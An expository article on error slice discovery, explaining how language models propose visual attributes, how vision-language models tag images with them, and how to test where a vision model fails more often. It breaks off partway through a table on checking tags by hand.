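# Finding a vision model's systematic errors by testing attributes that a language model proposes

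## What the method does, and what it needs

Error slice discovery is the search for kinds of image on which a computer vision model fails more often than it does overall. A vision model makes a prediction from an image, such as the breed of a dog or the position of each pedestrian in a street, and developers usually grade it by the share of test images it gets right. That share can be high even when the model does badly on a recognisable part of the data. One family of search methods asks a language model (a program such as ChatGPT that answers text with text) which visual properties might cause errors, then checks each suggestion against the vision model's actual errors. *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) is an early example.

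A model's average accuracy can easily hide a failure. Suppose a test set has 10,000 photos, 300 of them taken at night, and a model gets 96% of the daytime photos right but only half of the night ones. Its overall accuracy is still 94.6%. Real cases can be much more serious. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) cites Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 finding that leading companies' face analysis systems were much less accurate on women with darker skin. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar gap in models that classify skin lesions. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models for detecting collapsed lungs that had come to rely on whether a chest X-ray showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors typically insert as treatment. Such a model tends to miss patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis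 could be fatal.

Finding these groups would be easy if every image had a full description of its contents, but few datasets include one. Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan (2023) point out in *GELDA* that CUB-200, a popular collection of bird photos, has labels for species, colour and size but none for the background or for perching. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that adding such labels by hand usually costs too much for a large dataset. Looking through the errors without labels doesn't help much either. When d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) collected the faces on which a gender classifier did worst, in *The Spotlight*, they got a mix of blurred, badly lit, half-hidden and badly framed pictures.

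### The terms

A *slice* is a subset of the data whose members share a property, such as photos taken at night. An *error slice* is a slice on which the *tested model*, the vision model under investigation, does clearly worse than it does overall. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the usual condition, which for error rates comes to

e(S) − e(D) > τ

where e(S) is the error rate on the slice, e(D) the error rate on the whole dataset, and τ a margin that the investigator chooses. The margin varies a lot from paper to paper. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, the successor to HiBug, ask for a shortfall of 20 percentage points in accuracy, while HiBug itself flags any slice that falls below the overall accuracy.

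Papers also differ in what they compare a slice with. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare it with the images outside it instead of with the whole dataset. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a paper on medical images, compares images with and without an attribute inside a single true class. If a slice makes up a share p of the data, its gap to the overall error rate is (1 − p) times its gap to the error rate on the remaining images. For a rare slice, the two gaps are nearly equal. In a dataset of half women and half men, a ten-point gap between the women and the men is a five-point gap between the women and the average. A fixed margin over the overall error rate is therefore harder to reach for a large group than for a small one.

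An *attribute* is a visual property, such as hair colour, and a *value* is one of the settings it can take, such as blonde. A *tag* is the value that a model or a person has assigned to an image. (Chen and colleagues use "tag" in HiBug2 for the values themselves.) The distinction between value and tag matters because a tag can be wrong, as when a face with brown hair is tagged "blonde".

An *embedding* is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image or a text, so that similar items lie close together. A *vision-language model* relates images to text, and Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds in *Beyond Benchmarks*. A contrastive model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, places images and sentences in a shared embedding space, so that a photo of a dog on a sofa should land near those words. A generative model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Either kind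 can tag images. A contrastive model picks the value whose text lies nearest to the image, while a generative model answers a question about the image.

### One pass through the pipeline

Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to decide from a photo of a face whether the person is wearing lipstick. They used ResNet18, a small standard image network, and CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 photos of faces. They deliberately skewed the training data so that the network would rely on gender. The example is easy to follow because the flaw is known from the start.

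The first step is to ask ChatGPT for attributes of human appearance. The list includes hair colour, skin tone, gender, age, hats, beards and freckles, and the user can choose which to explore. A vision-language model called BLIP then generates the possible values for each attribute from a sample of the images. Next, BLIP assigns every face one value for each attribute. The result is a table with a row for each image, containing values such as female, young, blonde, serious and no beard.

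A program then gathers the images that carry each value and computes the tested model's accuracy on them. It can do the same for combinations of values, such as young women with brown hair. Any group whose accuracy falls below the model's overall accuracy goes on a list of suspected errors, already described by the values that define it.

Comparing accuracy by gender alone can largely hide a model's reliance on gender. Suppose 900 of 1,000 women and 20 of 1,000 men wear lipstick, and a model answers "lipstick" for every woman and for no man. It is right on 90% of the women and 98% of the men, but wrong on all 100 women without lipstick and all 20 men with it.

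Chen and colleagues therefore also compute how closely the model's answers go with each value. For the lipstick classifier, HiBug printed "Gender: female, Label: 1", which means that the model tends to answer "lipstick" when the face is a woman's. This tendency alone doesn't show a systematic error, since a perfect classifier would also answer "lipstick" for nine women in ten in the imagined data, where nine in ten wear it. To detect such an error, one has to split the women and the men by their true labels and check whether the answers still follow gender. Eyuboglu and colleagues define the slices in the chest X-ray example this way, as normal X-rays with a drain and collapsed lungs without one.

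### What an investigator has to supply

The method needs a validation set, meaning images that the tested model did not train on, each with the right answer for the task. For the lipstick classifier that answer is only "lipstick" or "no lipstick", since the method itself produces the tags for hair, age and the rest. Size matters a good deal. With the attribute list held fixed, Chen and colleagues' program flagged 49 error slices in a validation set of 500 images and 288 in one of 15,000, which they put down to the wider range of values in the larger set. (Both counts include every slice at or below the overall accuracy, so some of those slices are probably there by luck.)

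The method also needs the tested model's prediction for each image, in a form that can be marked right or wrong. This is trivial for classification. In object detection, one photo can hold many objects, so Gannamaneni and colleagues treat each object as a separate sample, score how well the model handled it (for example, by the overlap between the predicted and true regions), and apply a cut-off to the score. The method does not require the tested model's weights or internal activations, so an outsider who can only send images to a commercial model and read its answers can still run it.

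The remaining inputs are a short description of the task, a language model to propose attributes, and a vision-language model to tag images. A person has to write the description, because the question to the language model depends on the task. Both models can be replaced, and those from 2023 are now very old. Zhang and colleagues reran HiBug and HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 instead of the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, to avoid underrating the two methods. The language model can also be left out. Gannamaneni and colleagues take their attributes from an *operational design domain*, a description by safety experts of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For pedestrians, it includes age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden, among other attributes.

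The training data are optional but useful. HiBug calls a slice a "rare case" if its error rate is high and the training set contains few images like it, and checking the second condition requires access to the training set.

### Naming first or grouping first

HiBug and its successors are *hypothesis-first* methods, which name candidate attributes and then test whether those attributes are associated with errors. The older *data-first* approach groups images or errors, usually by clustering their embeddings, and then looks for a name for each group. HiBug2 (Chen et al.) calls the first order "tag-then-slice" and the second "slice-then-tag".

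Spotlight and Domino, both published in 2022, are the standard data-first methods. Spotlight searches the tested model's embeddings, taken from its final hidden layer, for a region where the loss (a measure of how wrong each prediction is) is high. Each image gets a weight that is 1 at the centre of the region and falls to 0 with distance, and the program moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average loss. The total weight must stay above a minimum, which d'Eon and colleagues set at 2% of the dataset for images, because otherwise the region would shrink to a few images with high loss. A person then looks at the images in the region and tries to say what they share. On the gender classifier, one region held faces in profile and another held mostly young children.

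Domino replaces the tested model's embeddings with CLIP's and automates the naming. It fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clusters, each with its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. Images therefore tend to end up together if they look alike and the model gets them wrong in the same way. To name a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase from a large stock whose embedding best matches the result. Alblas and colleagues cluster CLIP embeddings much as Domino does to test models that recognise military vehicles, but they name each cluster by giving ten of its images to GPT-5 mini and asking what the images have in common.

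The order matters because a slice that starts from a name is immediately readable, whereas someone still has to work out what a cluster contains. However, a hypothesis-first method cannot find a cause that is missing from its list.

Naming a slice afterwards is inconvenient, and the name can also be wrong. Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people slices from Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, and asked them to describe where an object detection model was failing. Their descriptions were right more often than the ones they gave for random samples of errors, so the clusters did carry information. But different people often described the same slice differently, and the number of images that fitted a description did not predict whether the model did worse on images of that kind. People can all see a group of photos as "stop signs in snow" even when the model detects stop signs in snow well.

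However, d'Eon and colleagues argue that it is extremely difficult to foresee every kind of input a model might fail on, and Chen and colleagues concede that HiBug will miss bugs tied to attributes its language model leaves out. Both points seem right. Later work has also made the two orders harder to distinguish.

[Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled: it should read "Both points are fair, and later work has blurred the line between the two orders."]

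Zhang and colleagues take some hypotheses from a language model's general knowledge and others from captions of a sample of the actual images. *PRIME* (2023) gets tags from an image-tagging model, with no list written beforehand, and uses them to search for hard groups. GELDA pairs a language model with vision-language models, much as HiBug does, but it finds imbalances in a dataset without testing a model.

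### Association and cause

A flagged value is associated with errors but may not cause them. Attributes are often correlated in photographs. Kabra and colleagues give the example of age and gender in CelebA, where young women far outnumber young men. If a model did badly on young faces in such a collection, comparing accuracies alone would not show whether age or gender was responsible. Chen and colleagues write of attributes "causing" failures, which is justified for the lipstick classifier because they deliberately introduced the cause. An investigator testing an ordinary model can't be sure that a flagged attribute is the cause.

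Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, tested gender classifiers in two ways and got different results. They first made the usual comparison of error rates across groups, using portraits of members of parliament, and the errors appeared to depend on gender and skin colour. But almost none of the light-skinned women in portraits of this kind have short hair, so skin colour and hair length vary together. They then generated matched sets of artificial faces, changing chosen attributes while holding others as constant as they could, and had people annotate the faces. In this test, the errors varied with gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

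Under either interpretation, the system makes more errors on the portraits of dark-skinned women, and this matters to anyone it misjudges. But the repair depends on which test an engineer relies on. An engineer relying on the first test would collect more photos of dark-skinned women, while one relying on the second would make sure the new photos also vary in hair length.

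## Asking a language model for attributes and values

Balakrishnan and colleagues could link errors to hair length only because they had thought to vary it. Similarly, a hypothesis-first method can test only the attributes on its list. Researchers have changed their questions to the language model several times since 2023, mostly to ask less about what the images contain and more about what could cause errors.

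### One general question

In HiBug, Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT a single question, which for the lipstick classifier was "Can you list some attributes to describe human appearance?" The question doesn't mention lipstick or errors, so the answer is a general list of attributes of people's appearance, such as nose shape, hair texture, freckles and tattoos.

The user has to choose among the suggestions because some are useless. ChatGPT listed height as an attribute for photos of faces and price range for photos of retail products, though the photos don't show either. For a ten-class task that included vehicles, all ten of its yes-or-no attributes were parts of animals, such as antlers and tusks. Chen and colleagues also warn that ChatGPT may offer nothing relevant when the task is uncommon.

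The values come from BLIP instead, because ChatGPT has no access to the dataset and might list values that never occur in it. The program asks BLIP questions about actual photos, of the form "What is the hair colour of the person in the image?" BLIP tends to give similar answers for similar photos, and asking about every photo would take too long, so the program clusters the photos by their embeddings, asks about a few representative photos, and pools the answers.

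This keeps the values close to the data, but nothing makes the answers follow a common scale. When Chen and colleagues ran HiBug on pose estimation (locating a person's limbs in an image) to compare it with HiBug2, the values for age included "young", "teens" and "12". The values for skin tone included "light and dark", "gray" and "Asian", which mixes colour with race. Those for height included "1 foot", "3 feet" and "5'8", and those for accessories included "no", "earrings" and "yes". Each answer might be reasonable for one photo, but together they make a poor set of choices.

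A poor set of choices can hide an error slice even if every tag is defensible. Suppose a vision model fails on 40 of 100 teenagers and 24 of 240 young adults. The vision-language model tags all the young adults "young", but it tags 60 of the teenagers "young", 30 "teens" and 10 "12". The "young" slice then has 300 people. If the vision model fails on 24 of the 60 teenagers in that slice, the slice's error rate is 48 in 300, or 16%. The 40% error rate on teenagers shows only in the two small slices of 30 and 10 people.

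### Asking in two steps

In GELDA, the user supplies a caption for the dataset, such as "a photo of a bird". Kabra and colleagues first ask GPT-3.5 for N attributes (which they call "categories") that visually distinguish images fitting the caption, and then ask for M examples of each attribute, which become its values. When they asked for values directly, without first asking for attributes, the answers covered the visual possibilities poorly.

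The third question to GPT-3.5 is whether the examples for an attribute are objects or items. It must answer yes or no and give a reason, since models tend to answer more accurately when they explain their answers. If the answer is yes, as for a sofa, an object detector does the tagging. If it is no, as for a colour scheme, a model that compares whole images with text does it.

Language models can give a different list each time they receive the same prompt, so Kabra and colleagues repeat each query several times and keep the N attributes and M values that come up most often. This makes the list easier to reproduce, but it also favours obvious attributes, because the method will probably drop an unusual one that appears in only one run out of five. Losing such attributes matters little for describing a dataset, which is GELDA's purpose, but it matters more for finding failures that nobody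 expected.

### How long the list should be

Kabra and colleagues also tested how many attributes and values to request. They used three datasets that people had already labelled in detail: DeepFashion (clothes), CelebA (faces) and CUB-200 (birds). The test was whether GPT-3.5, given only the caption, would come up with the labels that people had chosen. They defined recall as

recall = (number of human labels r with max over g of cos(T(r), T(g)) > 0.8) / (number of human labels)

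where g runs over the generated values, T turns a phrase into an embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. A human label therefore counts as found if at least one generated phrase is more than 0.8 similar to it.

Recall alone would favor longer lists, so they also measured repetition. They embedded the generated phrases and calculated the fraction of possible directions of variation needed to account for 95% of the differences between them. A low fraction means many phrases nearly repeat one another.

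Kabra and colleagues varied N and M from 3 to 20 each, so the longest lists had 400 values. Longer lists included more of the human labels but also more repetition. On the clothes and faces, once N reached 10, raising M added very little recall and a lot of repetition. On the birds, recall kept rising substantially with both numbers, though repetition also grew faster when there were many attributes. They chose N = 10 and M = 5 as a reasonable balance on all three datasets. They also wanted a compact list because every extra attribute is another hypothesis to test, and some will seem linked to errors by chance.

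Ten and five won't suit every domain. CUB-200's labels describe birds' individual body parts in detail, and the results on it suggest that detailed domains need a longer list.

The test is also a limited guide to finding errors, because it scores GPT-3.5 on matching attributes that people had already chosen to label, whether or not those attributes are related to a model's failures. CelebA's labels, for example, include "pointy nose" and "attractive".

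### Asking what could go wrong

HiBug2 bases its choice of attributes on the causes of errors. Chen and colleagues interviewed engineers, studied common mistakes, and sorted the causes into those that come from the data, such as rare cases and misleading correlations, and those that come from the task itself, such as hidden objects, small objects and low resolution. To cover both groups, they ask a language model for attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole.

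For problems in the data, they show GPT two photos of the same class and the current list of attributes, and ask it to add attributes on which the photos differ. Over many pairs, the list comes to reflect how the dataset varies. For problems in the task, the question depends on what the tested model does. With a classifier, they ask which attributes could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. One of the slices they later found was white teddy bears, which a classifier confused with polar bears. With object detection and pose estimation, they ask what might hide the object or cause the model to misplace it.

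They then fix the values in stages. GPT first lists possible values without looking at any images, which sets the scale. It then reviews a sample of the validation images and adds any missing values. After that the list doesn't change, and a program checks that every tag comes from it. If the thing an attribute describes may be absent from a photo, the values include "not visible". HiBug took its values from images because ChatGPT couldn't see the data, and those values lacked a common scale.

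HiBug2's list for pose estimation has more than 40 attributes, compared with HiBug's ten. It includes clothing colour and whether the legs are crossed, neither of which is on HiBug's list. The pose models often failed on people in black clothes and people crossing their legs. HiBug2 also used a newer language model than HiBug, so better questions don't account for all of the improvement in the list.

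Chen and colleagues defend long lists of attributes by arguing that nobody can tell in advance which ones will be useful. "Is a man-made object present?" sounds irrelevant to telling bears apart, but BLIP tended to misclassify black bears as sloth bears when the image contained an object such as a zoo fence. This is a good reason not to delete an attribute merely because it seems odd, but it doesn't justify keeping duplicates, and HiBug2's list has several. For example, "pose" can be "sitting" while a separate attribute records whether the person is sitting, and "sharpness" can be "blurry" while another records whether the image is blurred. These duplicates remain even though the prompt forbids overlap and GPT checks its own answers for it, so the two safeguards are not enough.

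### Sentences instead of tags

In GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues ask a language model for whole descriptions of failures. They give it a short account of the task, and it lists reasons why a vision model might fail. For an object detector, the account includes questions about when the detector might mistake something else for the object, miss the object, or assign it to the wrong class. Some answers, such as "cat colors", are broad, so a further step draws values for them from captions of the images. Others, such as "a white cat", are specific enough to test directly.

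The hypothesis "bicycle partially occluded by a person" is more specific than the tags "bicycle" and "occluded: yes", which also cover bicycles behind cars and trees. Adding the attribute "hidden by", with values such as person, car and nothing, would solve this case. "A dumpster that looks like a truck" is harder to express with attributes, because it would need an attribute for resemblance, with a value for everything a dumpster might resemble.

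Zhang and colleagues compared the two forms on their own benchmark of detection errors, which has 21 known error slices defined by three computer vision researchers. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each reported slice meant the same as a known one.

| | Slices reported | Share matching a known slice | Share of known slices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD (sentences) | 102 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
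| HiBug2 (tags) | 3,666 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

The last column corresponds to about 19 of the 21 known slices for sentences and 15 for tags. HiBug2's share of matches is low partly because it produces so many slices, 2,770 of which are combinations of three values. The benchmark also suits sentences, because nine of the 21 known slices have the form "X is mistakenly detected as Y", which is the subject of the first of the three questions, and because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the sentences and judged them. The comparison is good evidence that tags express relations badly, but weaker evidence of how much this matters for errors that were not chosen for a benchmark.

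A sentence can also match the right images but describe the wrong attribute. For the known slice of people inside cars, GH-ESD's best match was "out of focus person". Nine of the ten images that ranked highest for this sentence belonged to the slice, presumably because people often look blurred through a car window. An engineer who read only the sentence might collect blurry photos instead of photos of people in cars.

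The values of a good attribute divide up all the images, so an investigator can compare bicycles hidden by people with bicycles hidden by cars, and can check whether any images fit none of the values. A list of sentences doesn't divide up the images this way, and an investigator can't tell from the list what it omits. It makes sense to use attributes for conditions that vary across the whole dataset, such as lighting and size, and to add sentences for relations and lookalikes.

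### How newer language models do

Several results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the choice of language model matters little. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write the hypotheses, and scored each by the share of the ten top-ranked images that belonged to a known slice. The scores were 0.69, 0.68 and 0.67. However, the known slices depended on the setting of each photo, and the task description given to the models named all six settings, including grass, rock and water. The models hardly had to come up with anything new, so the result is little evidence about whether the choice of model matters for attributes that the user hasn't already mentioned.

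*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer test. It looks for objects and backgrounds that mislead models which answer questions about images, such as a bird feeder that leads a model to report a bird. GPT-4 proposes 32 candidates for each class, given only its name. Other language models, including Gemini, gave lists that overlapped substantially with GPT-4's, so the candidates are unlikely to be peculiar to one model. But models trained on similar text may well omit the same things. Hosseini and colleagues say they aim to find strong cues reliably, not to find them all.

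Completeness does seem to be the weak point. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports a study of 100 prompts for image generators, in which GPT-3 suggested ways that the resulting pictures might be biased. Five people judged each suggestion, mixed in with others drawn at random. They agreed with 90% of GPT-3's suggestions, but GPT-3 had produced only 54% of the biases that they thought relevant. For common social biases such as gender, it had produced 87%. GPT-3 is a very old model and the task is different, so the numbers won't carry over. Still, it is plausible that a language model does best on problems that people have often written about.

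Newer models still produce lists with overlapping entries. In a study that used GPT-5.2, Zhang and colleagues reran HiBug with 26 attributes they obtained by chatting with ChatGPT. Four of these (visibility, occlusion, truncation and partial visibility) largely describe how much of the object can be seen, and size, scale and distance also overlap. The values for "object state", which range from "closed" to "in use", overlap too, since an umbrella can be open and in use at once.

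### Checking the list

The first thing to look for is overlap, which does more harm within an attribute than between attributes. Two attributes that measure the same thing waste a test and clutter the results, but two values that fit the same image split a slice, as "young" and "teens" did above. In HiBug2, Chen and colleagues tell GPT not to list both "big" and "large" or put "multicolor" beside "red" and "blue". If an image can properly have two values at once, such as a hat and glasses under "accessories", each value should become its own yes-or-no attribute.

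The values should also cover every image, which is difficult when their number is fixed, as in some of Kabra and colleagues' lists. With M = 5, GPT-3.5 listed five species for a collection of 200, and the tagging model labelled 29.5% of the photos "sparrow". GPT-3.5 also listed five model years for cars, and the tagging model labelled 43.5% of the cars as 2010 models. Many of these images would have been labelled "other" if the lists had included that value. If too many images are labelled "other", the list needs more values.

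The next check is whether a person could identify the value from a photo. GPT-3.5's values for the "features" of a car included "edge detection" and "object detection", which are computer vision techniques, and its shapes for birds included "square" and "pentagon". Hosseini and colleagues filter out candidates that an object detector can't locate, such as sunlight. They also filter out parts of the object itself, such as a laptop's screen. They acknowledge that this filtering probably removed some of the strongest effects, so a candidate that fails with one tagging model may be worth testing again with a different one.

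Some values are visible but too vague for people to apply consistently. When Kabra and colleagues asked people to tag photos of clothes by style, with options such as "vintage" and "bohemian", no option won a majority for 33.6% of the photos. When people tagged the location of a car, this happened for 12.6% of the photos. Two people would notice a problem like this in about an hour if they tagged the same 50 images and compared their answers, before anyone pays to tag the whole dataset.

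The last check is granularity. Values should be about equally specific, unlike "young" and "12", and each should cover enough images to give a usable error rate. When there are very many values, Chen and colleagues have GPT group them, for example into "indoor" and "outdoor" backgrounds. But broad groups can hide failures, since "outdoor" includes both snowfields and car parks. A sensible compromise is to record the finer values and merge them only when they have too few images.

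A language model can do much of this checking if very long lists are split into batches. In *MAVias* (2024), a language model sorts tags into relevant and irrelevant ones. It overlooked some tags in longer lists, so the developers gave it 100 at a time. Some lists are far longer than that. In *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025), GPT-4o drew 12,848 candidate attributes from image captions, and the author then validated them and organised them into five broad categories.

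### A pedestrian detector's list, before and after

Suppose an engineer wants to know which pedestrians a detector misses. She asks a language model for attributes that describe pedestrians and collects values for them from a sample of street photos. The first list below is invented, but most of its faults appear in the real lists above.

| First list | Problem | Revised list |
|---|---|---|
| Age: young, teens, 12, elderly | Values overlap and differ in detail | Apparent age: child, adult, older adult, cannot tell |
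| Skin tone: light, dark, Asian | Mixes colour with race | Skin tone: light, medium, dark, not visible |
| Height: 3 feet, 5'8 | A photo doesn't show it reliably | Height in the image, in pixels |
| Clothing: coat, jacket, black | Mixes type with colour | Clothing shade: dark, medium, light, not visible |
| Visibility: 100%, 80%, 50%; occlusion: none, partial, heavy | Two attributes for one property, with gaps between the percentages | Share hidden by other things: none, under half, half or more; hidden mainly by: nothing, vehicle, person, other |
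| Accessories: yes, no, umbrella | "Umbrella" is also a "yes" | Open umbrella: yes, no; carrying a bag: yes, no, cannot tell |
| Mood: happy, sad | Too small to see on most pedestrians | Removed |
| (nothing on background or image) | Covers only the person | Light: day, dusk or dawn, night; clothing blends into background: yes, no; image blurred: yes, no |

The engineer can calculate the pixel height without a vision-language model, from the box that marks each pedestrian in the labelled data. It is also closer to the detector's task, since a tall person far away is a small target. The new "hidden mainly by" attribute can express "pedestrian partly hidden by a vehicle", which the first list could not.

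The revised list still describes only real pedestrians. If the detector also reports people who aren't there, the engineer can't tag those errors with an age or clothing. She needs to describe them with sentences instead, such as "a person on an advertising poster" or "a reflection of a person in a shop window". If safety experts have written an operational design domain for the system, she might also compare the list with it and add any condition that the language model left out.

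## Deciding which images have each attribute

After revising her list, the engineer testing the pedestrian detector has to record every attribute for each pedestrian in the test set. If there are 10,000 pedestrians and 11 attributes, she has a table of 110,000 cells to fill. A program can compute each pedestrian's height in pixels. For the other attributes she needs a vision-language model, and the best kind depends on the attribute.

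### Ways to tag an image

The fastest option is a contrastive model such as CLIP, which assigns each image the value whose phrase, such as "a pedestrian in dark clothing", has the embedding nearest the image's. The image embeddings can be saved and reused, so adding or rewording a value later takes almost no computation. Zhang and colleagues timed SigLIP, a model of the same kind, at 0.1 seconds per 1,000 images, excluding the time to compute the embeddings.

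However, a single embedding summarises the whole picture, so it doesn't reliably show whose coat is dark in a street scene with a dozen people. Each pedestrian should therefore be cropped first. The program also always assigns the nearest phrase, so a pedestrian gets a clothing tag even when a van hides all of the clothing.

In GELDA, Kabra and colleagues add a neutral caption so that an image isn't forced to take a tag that doesn't fit. They use BLIP's image-text matching, which scores how well an image and a sentence match. For a photo of a bird, the program scores "forest", "wetland" and the other habitats, along with the neutral caption "a photo of a bird". The best habitat becomes the tag only if it scores higher than the neutral caption. If "forest" is the best habitat at 0.62, the photo is tagged "forest" when the neutral caption scores 0.55, but gets no habitat tag when it scores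 0.70. They compare captions because BLIP's raw scores are too unpredictable for a fixed cut-off.

The neutral caption can score highest too often. When computer-generated living rooms were tagged by type of flooring, it scored higher than every flooring value in most of the images. The program also allows only one value per attribute, although a dress can be both formal and minimalist.

An open-vocabulary detector works well for attributes that are physical objects. It takes a phrase such as "umbrella" and returns a box around each match, with a score. GELDA uses a detector called OWLv2 and counts an object as present if a box scores above 0.3. The boxes make the tags easy to check by eye. A detector doesn't work for attributes such as weather or style, and if it misses an umbrella, the table will wrongly list it as absent.

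The most flexible option is to question a large multimodal model about each image. In HiBug2, Chen and colleagues send GPT-4V each image with all the attributes and their permitted values, and the model returns all the tags in one answer. Such a model can answer questions like "Are the legs crossed?" or "What is hiding this person?", and it can answer "not visible". Chen and colleagues also include worked examples in their prompts, which they say improved the results significantly.

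For the pedestrian list, the engineer could use CLIP on the whole photo to label day, dusk and night, a detector to find umbrellas and bags, and a multimodal model for everything else. Even if she uses the multimodal model for every attribute, CLIP and the detector are still useful as a check, because the images on which two methods disagree are the ones most worth looking at.

### A score instead of a tag

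A tag doesn't record how close the decision was. In GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues keep that information by replacing the tag with a number between 0 and 1. They give Qwen2.5-VL, a generative model that anyone can download, the coordinates of an object and a hypothesis such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and ask whether the hypothesis is true of that object. Before it writes a word, a model of this kind computes a number called a *logit* for every word it could write next, and a higher logit means a likelier word. The score uses the logits of two words:

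c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes is the logit for "yes" and z_no the logit for "no". Suppose that for one bicycle they are 4.0 and 2.6. Then c = 54.6 / (54.6 + 13.5) = 0.80. For a second bicycle they are 3.1 and 2.9, which gives 0.55. Both bicycles would get the tag "yes", but the first is a much clearer case. Only the difference between the logits matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves c unchanged.

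Zhang and colleagues compared this score with two simpler ones on part of their benchmark. They measured mean average precision, which is high when the images that fit a hypothesis rank above those that don't. The logit score reached 0.47, compared with 0.23 when the model wrote down a number and 0.18 when it answered "yes", "no" or "not sure". They found the written numbers unstable. Three possible answers give only three levels, so most images tie and the ranking is poor. An attribute can still have "not visible" as one of its values, because assigning those values doesn't require a ranking.

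The coordinates also seem to help. For "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the top ten results were correct when the question was about a particular face, compared with six when it was about the whole image. But this is weak evidence, since it comes from one hypothesis and a difference of two images.

A score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the images with that score fit the description. Zhang and colleagues treat the cut-off as a setting to choose for each model, with 0.5 as the default. With a graded score, the investigator can also check whether errors become more common as the score rises.

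### How accurate the tags have been

Kabra and colleagues tested BLIP and OWLv2 against the human labels in the three datasets they had used to decide the length of the list. They measured AUC, the chance that a random image with an attribute scores higher for it than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. BLIP averaged 0.78 on DeepFashion's clothes, 0.74 on CelebA's faces and 0.70 on CUB-200's birds. OWLv2 averaged 0.65, 0.71 and 0.67. They think BLIP did better because more of the labels describe the whole image than describe objects in it. Neither model did very well. With an AUC of 0.70, the image without the attribute gets the higher score three times in ten.

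They also had 12 people tag between 200 and 400 images from each of four datasets. People mostly agreed with BLIP about the habitats of birds and the locations of cars. They agreed less about the colour schemes of living rooms and the style of clothes, where "bohemian" was confused with "vintage" and "formal" with "minimalist". People also often disagreed with one another on these attributes, so their disagreement with BLIP is partly due to ambiguous values.

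How accurately CLIP recognises an attribute depends on the kind of photo as well as the attribute. Gannamaneni and colleagues report from earlier work that CLIP was as good as the best comparable methods at recognising gender, skin tone and age in CelebA's portraits, but did worse on pedestrians in Cityscapes' street scenes. They blame complex poses, poor light and people partly hidden behind other things.

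Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, used a generative model called LLaVA to check their results, and so had to find out how far they could trust it. The supplement to *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* gives the accuracy of two versions on three types of question:

| | Main object (ImageNet) | Facial attributes (CelebA) | Ways a photo is unusual (ImageNet-X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (October 2023) | 85% | 77% | 39% |
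| LLaVA-NeXT (January 2024) | 71% | 79% | 48% |

ImageNet-X labels photos with 16 factors, such as orientation, that set them apart from a typical photo of the same thing. When asked whether a photo had a given factor, LLaVA-1.5 did worse than a coin toss because it answered "yes" far too often. It answered "yes" for 85% of the photos that had the factor and 70% of those that didn't. Some of the "yes" answers counted as wrong may be defensible, since a photo can have a property that doesn't set it apart from a typical one.

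Even with the better accuracy on faces, many tags for rare attribute values would be wrong. LLaVA-1.5 correctly labelled 75% of the faces that had an attribute and 77% of those that lacked it. Suppose it is equally accurate for hats, and 100 of 1,000 people wear one. It would tag 75 of them "hat", along with about 207 of the 900 people without one, so only about a quarter of the faces tagged "hat" would have one.

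*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model recognises a landmark or a species in a way that catches models that say "yes" too easily. The model is asked about the right name and, in separate questions, about three wrong ones. It passes only if it answers "yes" to the right name and "no" to the others. A model that always answers "yes" fails every time, and one that guesses passes one time in 16. The engineer can check attributes in a similar way, by asking separately whether a pedestrian's clothing is dark, medium or light and setting aside any pedestrian who gets more than one "yes".

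Zhang and colleagues compared somewhat newer models on NICO++, the set of photos of animals, plants and vehicles in six settings that they had also used to compare language models. They again measured Precision@10, the share of the ten top-ranked images that belong to a known slice. SigLIP scored 0.51, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 0.69 and GPT-4o 0.71. The two generative models were clearly better than SigLIP, which is contrastive, and Qwen, which is small and free, was almost as good as the commercial GPT-4o. However, Precision@10 doesn't measure how many images with the attribute a model misses.

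All these models are old, and current ones are probably more accurate. But CLIP's trouble with pedestrians shows that good results on one kind of image don't guarantee good results on another, so an investigator has to measure the tags' accuracy on her own data.

### Checking a sample by hand

To measure how accurate the model's tags are, she has people tag a small sample of the images and compares their tags with the model's. For each value, she needs the tag precision, which is the share of images tagged with the value that have it, and the tag recall, which is the share of images with the value that got the tag.

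A practical sample is 60 images for each value, drawn at random from all the images with that tag. The draw has to be random because the highest-scoring images are the easiest. Images tagged with one value also serve as the untagged images for the others, so one sample gives both numbers. Here is an invented result for clothing shade among 10,000 pedestrians:

| Model's tag | Pedestrians with the tag | Checked | People say "dark" | Estimated number dark |
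|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 4,000 | 60 | 54 | 3,600 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 60 | 9 | 450 |
| Light | 2,000 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Not visible | 1,000 | 60 | 12 | 200 |

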